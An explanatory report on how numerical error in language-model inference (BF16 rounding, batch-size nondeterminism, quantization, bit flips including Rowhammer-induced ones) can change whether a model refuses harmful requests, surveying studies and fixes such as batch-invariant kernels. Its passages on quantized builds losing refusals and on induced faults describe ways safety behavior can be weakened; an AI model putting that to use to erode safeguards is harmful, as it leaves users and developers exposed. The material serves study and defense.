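# Hardware faults, numerical nondeterminism and quantization error as threats to the safety behavior of language models

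## What is an inference stack, and where do numerical errors enter it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as a request for help building a weapon. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Generating an answer requires loading the weights onto a chip and running a great deal of arithmetic, which is called inference.

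The arithmetic is approximate because chips store each number in a limited number of binary digits. Most steps therefore round a little, and setups that differ in chip, software or number format can round differently. Chips also occasionally produce plainly wrong results, and an attacker with the right access can cause such errors deliberately. Developers test a model's safety training on one combination of chip and software, but the model users interact with often runs on another. Whether numerical differences alone can change what a model refuses is therefore an empirical question.

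### From prompt to answer

The software splits a user's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplication by large matrices of weights (*Edge Deployment of Small Language Models*, 2025). These multiplications take place in an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

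One more matrix multiplication follows the last layer. It turns the final vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, put the vocabulary at 32,000 to 152,000 tokens, so this last step yields tens of thousands of scores or more, from which the software must pick one token. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

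$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the choice with the words "So long and thanks for". The next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up in about a third of the draws. The temperature $T$ changes these probabilities. If those four tokens were the whole vocabulary and the figures were for $T = 1$, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" to 58 percent and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 35 percent. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is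 why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide inference into a prefill phase, which processes the whole prompt, and a decode phase, which produces one token per step. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two vectors for each earlier token in each layer, in a memory area called the key-value cache. The cache takes about 40 GiB for a single request with 128,000 tokens of context on a 70-billion-parameter model. It is another place where the software stores numbers at limited precision, and every later token depends on it.

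### The parts of the stack

The inference stack is everything that turns a model's weights into answers. It includes the number format, any quantization (storing or computing numbers with fewer bits), the kernels, the serving engine, the batching and the chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The serving engine loads the model, accepts requests and calls the kernels. Batching means running several users' requests through the network together. Modern engines can change the batch at every decoding step, as Li and colleagues explain, so the number of requests sharing the chip may change from one token to the next.

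These parts interact, so it is hard to describe a stack by naming only one. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the computer maker Dell, gives two examples. If a chip has no native 4-bit arithmetic, the software silently converts 4-bit numbers to 16-bit before computing with them. When a compiler merges several operations into one, it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which may increase or reduce the error that quantization already introduced.

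Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. Of these, 121 were programs that users run on their own machines, 51 were managed platforms and 28 were routers that pass requests to another provider. A customer of a managed platform or a router sees little of the stack. Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers who run their own stack report the engine and its version, the exact model file and its precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, the prompt template and any optimizations that could matter.

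The model's name cannot replace such a list. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a quantized copy often keeps the original's name, although its arithmetic differs. Du and colleagues note that even without quantization, two replicas of a service may run the same downloaded model in different 16-bit formats because of a library default.

Some differences between stacks have nothing to do with numerical error, and these can be much larger than the ones that do. In Pape and colleagues' tests, Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers, inserted an extra start-of-text token into prompts. Removing it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, by 8.34 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised another small model's score on the same problems from 0.08 to 93.18 percent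 just by increasing the maximum answer length from 8 tokens to 1,024. Careful researchers match settings like these across stacks before attributing a difference to numerical error.

### Number formats and rounding

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the exponent sets the scale, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the three formats that matter most for language models by storing the number 1.00012 in each.

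| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 1.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | about 1.00098 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 1.0078 | 1.0 |

FP32 stores the value with an error of about 0.00000004. Both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to 1, because it is much closer to 1 than to the next number they can represent. BF16 has the same number of exponent bits as FP32, so it covers the same range, up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, but with very few digits of precision. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16 but cannot represent numbers above 65,504.

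Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 value, 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added. FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but in other sums the order can still cause smaller differences.

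A matrix multiplication is made of long sums of this kind, and a GPU splits each sum among many units that work in parallel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces some of the roundings to single operations such as exponentials and square roots, which the chips approximate, and others to the sums. The hardware fixes part of the order of addition. On Nvidia's A100, for example, the unit for BF16 arithmetic adds eight products at a time to a running total. Software determines the rest of the order, which depends on the library version and the shapes of the matrices, and those shapes depend on how many requests are in the batch. In the multiplications that Cankaya modeled, the running total is in FP32, and the GPU rounds to BF16 when it stores the result. This makes the error much smaller than in the three-number example but does not remove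 it.

Very little of this is random. Cankaya repeated the same computations with the same chip model, software versions, quantization format, kernels, division of work among GPUs and batch size. The results were identical to the last bit, except with one kernel, used for certain integer-quantized models, that adds the results from parallel units in whatever order they finish.

Users nevertheless see nondeterminism, meaning different outputs from the same weights, prompt and settings. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in batch size, which depends on a server load that no single user can see or control. Batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch, would remove that cause.

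### Four sources of error

Rounding that varies with batch and hardware is one of four ways the numbers in a deployed model can differ from those in the tested one. Another is quantization, in which an operator replaces a model's 16-bit weights with less precise ones, for instance 4-bit, so that the model fits on a smaller or cheaper chip.

In a hardware fault, by contrast, the chip fails to do what its design specifies. A manufacturing defect, wear or a stray particle can cause a bit flip, in which a stored or computed binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or vice versa. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware raises no error signal. People can also induce faults deliberately, in an experiment or an attack. One way is to exploit Rowhammer, a weakness in which repeated access to some rows of memory can disturb bits in neighboring rows.

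| Source of error | Which requests does it affect? | Accidental or chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding that varies with batch and hardware | Every request, by an amount that varies | Accidental |
| Quantization | Every request to the quantized copy | Chosen, usually to save memory or money |
| Random hardware faults | Usually only some | Accidental |
| Induced faults | Usually only some | Chosen, by an attacker or experimenter |

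The entries simplify slightly. A fault in an activation affects one request or one batch, but a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later request until someone reloads the model. Operators choose quantization to save resources, but they seldom know which answers the lost precision will affect.

The errors differ in size too. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4 percent. A bit flip has no such limit, and its effect depends on which bit it hits. In BF16 the number 1 has the bits 0 01111111 0000000. Flipping the last bit gives 1.0078, a change about the size of an ordinary rounding step. Flipping the first bit instead gives −1, and flipping the second gives infinity. Among errors from the stack's normal operation, Cankaya found that number format and quantization had the largest effect on a model's internal values, followed by how the software implements attention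 and then the chip model. Batch size ranked lower.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. To measure refusals, evaluators run a fixed set of harmful prompts through the model and label each answer. Two common sets are AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful ones. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines:

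$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts refused}}{\text{harmful prompts tested}}$$

Many evaluations also include harmless prompts to catch over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it should have fulfilled. According to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), the rates from such evaluations go directly into model cards, the documents developers use to describe a model and its safety.

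The judge is whatever assigns the labels, and judges apply different rules. The simplest is a list of phrases. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains "sorry", "cannot assist" or a similar expression. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) combines a phrase list with LlamaGuard, a separate model that marks answers as safe or unsafe. Other evaluators give a language model written instructions. Those in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) let the judge record a refusal only if the answer both declines and withholds the harmful content, so an apology followed by full instructions does not count, although a phrase list would score it as a refusal.

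*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses three labels instead of two: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Safe compliance covers answers that engage with a harmful prompt without doing any harm.

A model badly damaged by numerical errors may answer in gibberish. A phrase list counts gibberish as compliance because it contains no apology. The judge in *RAS* (2026) does not, because it checks whether an answer could directly help with the harmful request. A drop in the refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more willing to help with harmful requests or has only stopped writing coherent sentences.

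The decoding method also matters. Under greedy decoding, an evaluator normally collects one answer per prompt and labels it yes or no. With 100 prompts, one changed label moves the rate by one percentage point. If two greedy runs use the same weights, prompts and settings but disagree about a prompt, the cause must be the stack or the judge. Under sampling, two runs can disagree by chance even on perfect hardware. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation* works at temperature 1, so it treats the refusal of each prompt as a probability, which takes repeated answers to estimate. A judge that is itself a language model runs on its own inference stack and is subject to the same numerical errors as the model it labels.

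## How could a small numerical error change a refusal?

A numerical error can change a refusal only by changing a token. Under greedy decoding, the error must give a different token the highest logit, which is easier when the original token led by a small margin.

### The logit margin

Suppose the network has processed a harmful prompt and the software is about to pick the first token of the reply. Some tokens, such as "Sorry", begin a refusal, and others, such as "Sure", begin an answer. The logit margin is the lead of the best refusing token over the best complying one:

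$$m = z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}}$$

If $m$ is positive, greedy decoding begins a refusal. A second inference stack computes slightly different logits, off by $e_{\text{refuse}}$ and $e_{\text{comply}}$ from those of the first. The choice changes from refusing to complying when

$$e_{\text{comply}} - e_{\text{refuse}} > m$$

Only the error in the difference matters. An error that raises both logits by the same amount changes nothing, however large it is.

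BF16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Say one stack computes 12.285 for the refusing token and 12.279 for the complying one, and stores both in BF16. The halfway point between the neighboring values 12.25 and 12.3125 is 12.28125, so the refusing score rounds up to 12.3125 and the complying score rounds down to 12.25. The refusing token leads by one rounding step. Another stack adds the same products in a different order and gets 12.280 and 12.283. Now the refusing score rounds down, the complying score rounds up, and greedy decoding begins to comply. Differences of 0.005 or less before rounding have become an error of 0.125 in the stored margin. (If only one of the two scores had moved, the result would have been a tie, which the software breaks by some fixed rule.)

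The refusing token was only slightly ahead before the error, though. If the software sampled between just these two tokens at temperature 1, a lead of 0.0625 would give the refusing token a 51.6 percent chance, and the error would lower that to 48.4 percent. With a lead of 5, the same error would lower its chance only from 99.3 to 99.2 percent. Ordinary rounding, including the kind that varies with batch size, can therefore change the first token only on prompts where the top two tokens were already almost equally likely.

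In practice, many replies begin with "I", which can lead to "I can't help with that" or to "I can explain", so the choice between refusing and answering may come at the second or third token. The same condition applies to that token.

### One changed token changes the rest

Each chosen token becomes part of the network's next input, so once two runs differ in one token, they continue different texts, and every later margin between candidate tokens depends on the text so far. For example, once a reply has begun with "Sure", further compliance is more likely.

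Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how often a very small error changes whether a model refuses. The test gave 562 harmful requests to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Each reply began with eight preset tokens that read like compliance, which leaves many replies near the boundary between complying and refusing. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same weights, every token matched in both models checked. 8-bit copies of the three models predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals but reproduced only 8, 35 and 7 percent of their replies word for word.

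Most of the rewritten replies kept their label. The judge's verdict changed for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of prompts.

### Churn and net shift

Those percentages are churn, the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. The net shift is what remains after opposite changes cancel. If $a$ of $n$ prompts change from refusal to compliance and $b$ change from compliance to refusal, then

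$$\text{churn} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{net shift in the refusal rate} = \frac{b-a}{n}$$

If five of 100 prompts change from refusal to compliance and five change the other way, the churn is 10 percent and the net shift is zero. Kaya's 8-bit copies came close to this, with rates of harmful output that moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in decisions unrelated to refusal. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested eight reward models, which score answers so that a developer or a program can choose the better of two. They ran the models at full precision and in 4-bit versions on 2,985 pairs of answers. One 4-bit version got 60 decisions wrong that the full-precision model had got right, and corrected 59 that it had got wrong. Its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points,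 although 4 percent of its decisions changed. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. Between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction, and accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points.

The effects of numerical errors don't always cancel out, even when the errors have no preferred direction. In the smallest model that Shewale and colleagues tested, 4-bit quantization made 133 correct decisions wrong and 71 incorrect ones right, so accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The original model had made about 2,613 correct decisions and 372 incorrect ones, which means quantization changed about 5 percent of the correct decisions and 19 percent of the incorrect ones. The incorrect decisions were individually less stable, but accuracy still fell because there were far fewer of them.

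Models often refuse most of the harmful prompts in a refusal test, so numerical noise can lower the refusal rate even if it doesn't systematically favor compliance. For example, if a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, noise could turn any of those 95 refusals into compliance, but it could add at most five refusals.

### Is refusal unusually fragile?

Research suggests that refusal might be more sensitive to numerical errors than other behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Gemma and Llama-2 models and found that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. If so, when an error makes a reply open without a refusal, the training does little to stop the model from complying in the rest of it.

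Later work shows that this concentration depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token in 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still recognize harmful content far into a reply, even where this recognition has little effect on their next-token choices, and that they recognize it better as the reply gets longer. The recognition is hard to detect at the reply's own tokens but clear at the marker tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

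The other finding concerns the activations. The vector for one token holds several thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to Kaya's summary, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that how far the activations lie along a single direction in this space largely determines whether the model refuses. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, describe a small set of directions instead of one, concentrated in the earliest output tokens.

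Whether a small numerical error weakens refusal depends on the kind of error. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random error typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so it would have little effect on a refusal that depends on a single direction. Quantization errors are not fully random. Xu and colleagues rounded the key-value cache of eleven models to a few bits and saw refusals collapse abruptly in some. They say the collapse depends on whether the channels (single positions in the vector) that carry refusal also have unusually large values, which are hard to quantize.

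If refusals depend on a shared direction, many could also reverse at about the same level of numerical error. In the mathematical model of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a single critical layer decides all refusals, so their margins are similar in size. If every margin were exactly 1, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would reverse fewer than one refusal in 2,000, while a standard deviation of 2 would reverse 31 percent. A test at a slightly higher precision would therefore reveal almost none of the reversals that occur at the lower one.

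Small numerical errors may rarely change refusals of overtly harmful requests. Ferrara (2026) argues in *QuantiBias* that developers train models directly to refuse such requests, so those refusals should have wide margins. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model in that study refused about 98 percent of them at every level of quantization, down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Ferrara notes that wide margins would explain these measurements but are not proven. If the explanation is right, ambiguous and disguised prompts are the fragile cases, and a test that used only overtly harmful requests would find very few failures.

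### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers have also tested refusal by adding noise to models directly. Kaya cites two studies in which this weakened safety behavior. Shahani and colleagues (2025) added noise to the activations, and Liu and colleagues (2026) added it to the weights. Neither group matched the noise to the error that a real quantizer makes, so their results show that enough noise erodes refusal but not that deployed models are exposed to that much.

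In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact within a region around the original weights, which they call a safety basin. They first scored answers with a list of refusal phrases. The basin was still there when they scored answers with LlamaGuard 2, and when they replaced the prompts with a set based on uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

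*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to its weights. A hypothetical 4-bit format with 16 levels spaced evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 would have gaps of about 0.0067 between levels and a typical rounding error of about 0.002, not far below that noise level. Real formats choose a separate range for each small group of weights, so their rounding error varies from group to group.

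The basin describes average behavior over prompts and over random draws of noise. The average over prompts limits the net shift in refusals, but some prompts can still change from refusal to compliance while others change the other way. The average over noise may not match the effect of quantization, because a quantized build contains one particular error, which may have a larger or smaller effect than a typical random draw.

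### Do small margins predict which answers change?

If the margin account is right, label changes should be concentrated among the answers with the smallest margins. Researchers have found this pattern in nearly every setting they have checked.

The largest test concerns social bias rather than refusal. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 5.1 million answers from ten models before and after quantizing each model in five ways. For questions with fixed options, it measured uncertainty as entropy, scaled from 0 (all the probability is on one option) to 1 (the options are equally likely). Answers with an entropy above 0.66 changed 10 to 20 percent of the time across datasets, while fewer than 2 percent of answers below 0.33 changed in most datasets. Overall, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than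 confident ones.

The SocialStigmaQA dataset works almost as a control. The models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, and less than 1 percent of answers changed after quantization. Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers changed. They caution that this training may have altered more than uncertainty.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined single tokens in two models that fill in several positions of a text at once. Where the margin was below 0.1, quantization changed 47 percent of the tokens in one model and 51 percent in the other, which is what one would expect if noise decided near ties at random.

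When a model only narrowly prefers one token and a numerical error changes its choice, the replacement is the token that was already in second place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined quantized models that call software tools and found that only 0.18 percent of their failures were new. The original model already made the other mistakes occasionally. If the same holds for refusals, most of the requests that a model starts complying with after quantization would be ones that the original model would also have complied with if sampled a few times.

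Shewale and colleagues turned the account into a formula. Suppose quantization adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a margin $m$. The chance that the decision changes is then

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The chance is 50 percent at a margin of zero, 16 percent at one $\sigma$ and 2.3 percent at two. In their reward models, 89 to 100 percent of all changes occurred within two $\sigma$ of zero. The share of decisions in that zone fell from 25 percent in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7 percent in one with 8 billion, which would explain why the smaller models changed more. The formula erred on the high side in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, usually by 20 to 45 percent.

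Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) disagree with the noise picture. Across sixteen language models, according to Kaya, they found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise to them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their rule as

$$m' \approx c \cdot m + b$$

where $m'$ is the margin after quantization and $c$ is usually below one. Shrinking alone never changes a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive $c$ is still positive. It only makes the margin easier to overturn. The changes have to come from the offset $b$ or from scatter around the line, and the two have different consequences. Scatter produces changes in both directions. An offset moves every margin the same way, so it can produce a net shift.

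The evidence that quantization shrinks the margin is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026) found that a plain 4-bit format narrowed the gap between the top two logits on two benchmarks, even among questions that the model answered correctly both before and after quantization. Hua and colleagues found that the overall spread of uncertainty stayed about the same, while the uncertainty of individual answers changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the straight line to compressed versions of a small decision model, but a simpler pattern held up better, which was that the items that changed tended to have smaller original margins. When one item that changed was compared with one that did not, the changed item had the smaller original margin 72 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the compression method.

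### Where margins fail

The margin is more reliable for ranking answers by how likely they are to change than for calculating how many will change. Shewale and colleagues also tested three ordinary chat models as judges. They defined the margin as the difference between the logits for the verdicts "A" and "B", which is much closer to a refusal margin than a reward model's score is. For one model, the formula predicted that 23.6 percent of verdicts would change, but 37.6 percent did. Verdicts changed even at margins of three to five $\sigma$, which bell-shaped noise would almost never reach.

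Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026), in the only study in this group to examine refusal margins directly, compared random weight noise with real 4-bit error at the first token of the reply. As expected, the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, but more of them broke than the noise model had predicted. It would therefore be unsafe to use a model's margins and an assumed noise level to set an upper limit on how many refusals are at risk.

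Simple measurements of a whole build also don't show whether it has lost refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined eleven 4-bit builds, seven of which refused much less than their originals although the quality of their text had held up. The change in entropy at the first token did not separate those seven from the rest. One possible reason is that entropy doesn't measure the refusal margin. A model that splits its probability among "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I" has high entropy even if all three lead to a refusal. The refusal direction was no better as a signal, since in every build it stayed almost parallel to the original's, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would be identical). Eleven builds are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a check that misses drops this large is of little practical use. Kaya likewise found that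 4-bit error moves a model's state along the refusal direction in builds whose behavior stays the same.

The first token also doesn't determine the label on its own. In Kaya's test, many replies from one model began with the compliant opening, shifted into something that sounded like a refusal, then started to comply and reached the 128-token limit at about that point. The automatic judge often labeled these replies harmless, but their human labels were "harmful". Nobody could have predicted the label of such a reply from the margin at its start.

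## Do batching and hardware differences change what a model refuses?

Changing the batch size or GPU type can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers, which shifts the logits slightly. This often changes the wording of a long answer but has seldom changed whether a model refuses, at least in the small models researchers have tested at 16-bit precision. Changes in refusal are much more frequent with one common 8-bit method.

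### Why other people's requests affect an answer

The BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is either 1 or 1.0078, depending on the order of addition, and a GPU can change that order by dividing the work differently. If one core starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, the total stays at 1. If a second core adds the two small numbers first and the kernel then combines the results, the total is 1.0078.

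Whether a kernel splits its sums depends on how much work the GPU has. A large batch contains enough separate sums to occupy every core, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel divides each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. According to Thinking Machines, this kind of switch is how a changing server load alters users' answers. It can affect all three operations in a language model that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention, and normalization, which rescales each token's vector.

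An older explanation is that nondeterminism comes from concurrency. Many cores add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the order differs on every run. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of addition as a matter of thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines quotes their wording as an example of an incomplete explanation. As a counterexample, it notes that a GPU multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times returns exactly the same result each time, although many cores work on it concurrently. The kernels normally used to generate text do not add results in the order in which cores finish.

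Some kernels do, and the older explanation is right for those. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a kernel of this type 50 times on identical inputs for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. In 15 of the combinations, all 50 results were different. The exception that Cankaya found, a kernel for certain integer-quantized models, works the same way.

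If order of arrival were the main cause of varying answers, they would vary even on a private server handling one request at a time. If batch size is the main cause, an evaluator can repeat a result exactly by controlling the whole batch, which a customer of a shared service cannot do. Cankaya's repeated runs at a fixed batch size were bit-identical, which supports the batch-size explanation.

Thinking Machines also measured the effect on a large model by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights, at temperature 0. It let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but at the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so most of the variety must have arisen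 later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### How much do outputs vary?

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. All runs used greedy decoding, so with exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers in all 12 configurations. The table shows how much the results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied across configurations.

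| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 (points) | Same, FP32 | Standard deviation of answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Same, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.04 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 1.59 | 0.23 | 4,015 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.13 | 124 | 3 |

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the first model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The examination has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. The length of the model's answers to the same problem varied by about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and not at all in FP32.

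The wording of a model's answers changes far more often than its accuracy does. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the first model's BF16 answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations, although accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. In FP32, 2.2 percent of them diverged. Four GPUs tended to produce more variation than two, and small batches more than large ones.

Cooper and colleagues tested the effect of GPU type alone by running three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with the same software and batch size. In BF16, 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. This happens because the software libraries select different kernels for different GPUs, and because tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, round their internal sums differently from one hardware generation to the next.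 Nvidia does not document how the rounding differs.

The prompt template nearly spoiled the same experiment. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, so when a set of runs extended past midnight, the models on different GPUs received slightly different prompts. Up to 37.6 percent of problems appeared to diverge because of the hardware, but the hardware caused none of that divergence. The group then held the date constant and started again.

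Their data also show how small the differences are. Moving between GPUs in BF16 changed the lead of the top token over the runner-up by a median of 0.063 logit units. The typical lead was between 4 and 19 units, so most tokens were safe. About 1 percent of tokens, however, had a lead of less than 0.1. If each token has a chance $p$ of changing, the chance that an answer of $L$ tokens contains at least one change is

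$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is 0.3 percent, a 500-token answer has a 78 percent chance of diverging somewhere, but its first 10 tokens have only a 3 percent chance. With the measured margins and shifts, the group's version of this formula typically predicted 1.5 times as much divergence as occurred, which is fairly close for such a simple model.

Batching and hardware differences may change refusals less often than they change answers to math problems. A model often settles whether to refuse within its first few tokens, while a long calculation has thousands of points where two tokens could be so nearly tied that a small numerical difference changes which one is chosen. A reasoning model that works through a request at length before deciding whether to refuse would have more of these points, so its refusals would be less stable.

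Number format can matter even more than the chip. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware and found that greedy output differed for 49 to 100 percent of prompts. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19 percent of answers to school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. None of these three groups tested refusals.

### How to make inference repeatable, and what it costs

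To make a kernel batch-invariant, engineers have to fix the order in which it adds numbers. For matrix multiplication, they can compile one version of the kernel and use it for every shape. Attention takes more care because its sums run over all earlier tokens and are too long for one core. Kernels usually split these sums into equal pieces, and the number of pieces depends on how busy the GPU is. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. For 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than four of 250.

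Both methods slow the server somewhat. With the first version from Thinking Machines, a server took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests that normally took 26. SGLang, a widely used serving engine, added a deterministic mode soon afterward. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 percent. In one of its tests, 50 trials with varying batches produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Another engine, vLLM, has a similar option, which its documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes as still in beta and off by default.

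A single request that needs deterministic output can slow down the other requests in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran ten ordinary requests on SGLang and got 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to go through slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

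LLM-42 avoids this by checking tokens before releasing them to the user. The server first generates a few dozen tokens with its normal fast kernels. It then runs the same tokens through the model again in a single pass that always has the same shape, and therefore the same order of addition. If the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens. If they disagree, it keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass and continues from there. It also overwrites the key-value cache with the values from the checking pass, because small errors left in the cache could change a later token. The method is practical because mismatches are rare, and in one test more than half of the requests had none.

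Another approach is to use higher precision, which leaves the order of addition unchanged but makes the resulting errors so small that they rarely change a token. Running everything in FP32 does this but takes considerably more computing resources. LayerCast, an alternative from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. To reduce differences between BF16 and FP16 outputs, Du and colleagues tried a method that needs even less computation. They recomputed only the model's last multiplication in FP32, and only when the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. On one GPU type, this raised the share of prompts with identical output by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4 percent to the response time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where most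 of the error came from earlier layers.

ReproFuse, the method from Cooper and colleagues, combines FP32 arithmetic with an order of addition that depends only on the shapes of the matrices. Instead of tensor cores, it uses a simpler instruction whose result an international standard specifies to the last bit. With this method, the main matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Attention still used ordinary kernels, which caused a difference of one token in one mathematics answer. This was the only remaining difference in the test, and the final result of that calculation was the same on every GPU.

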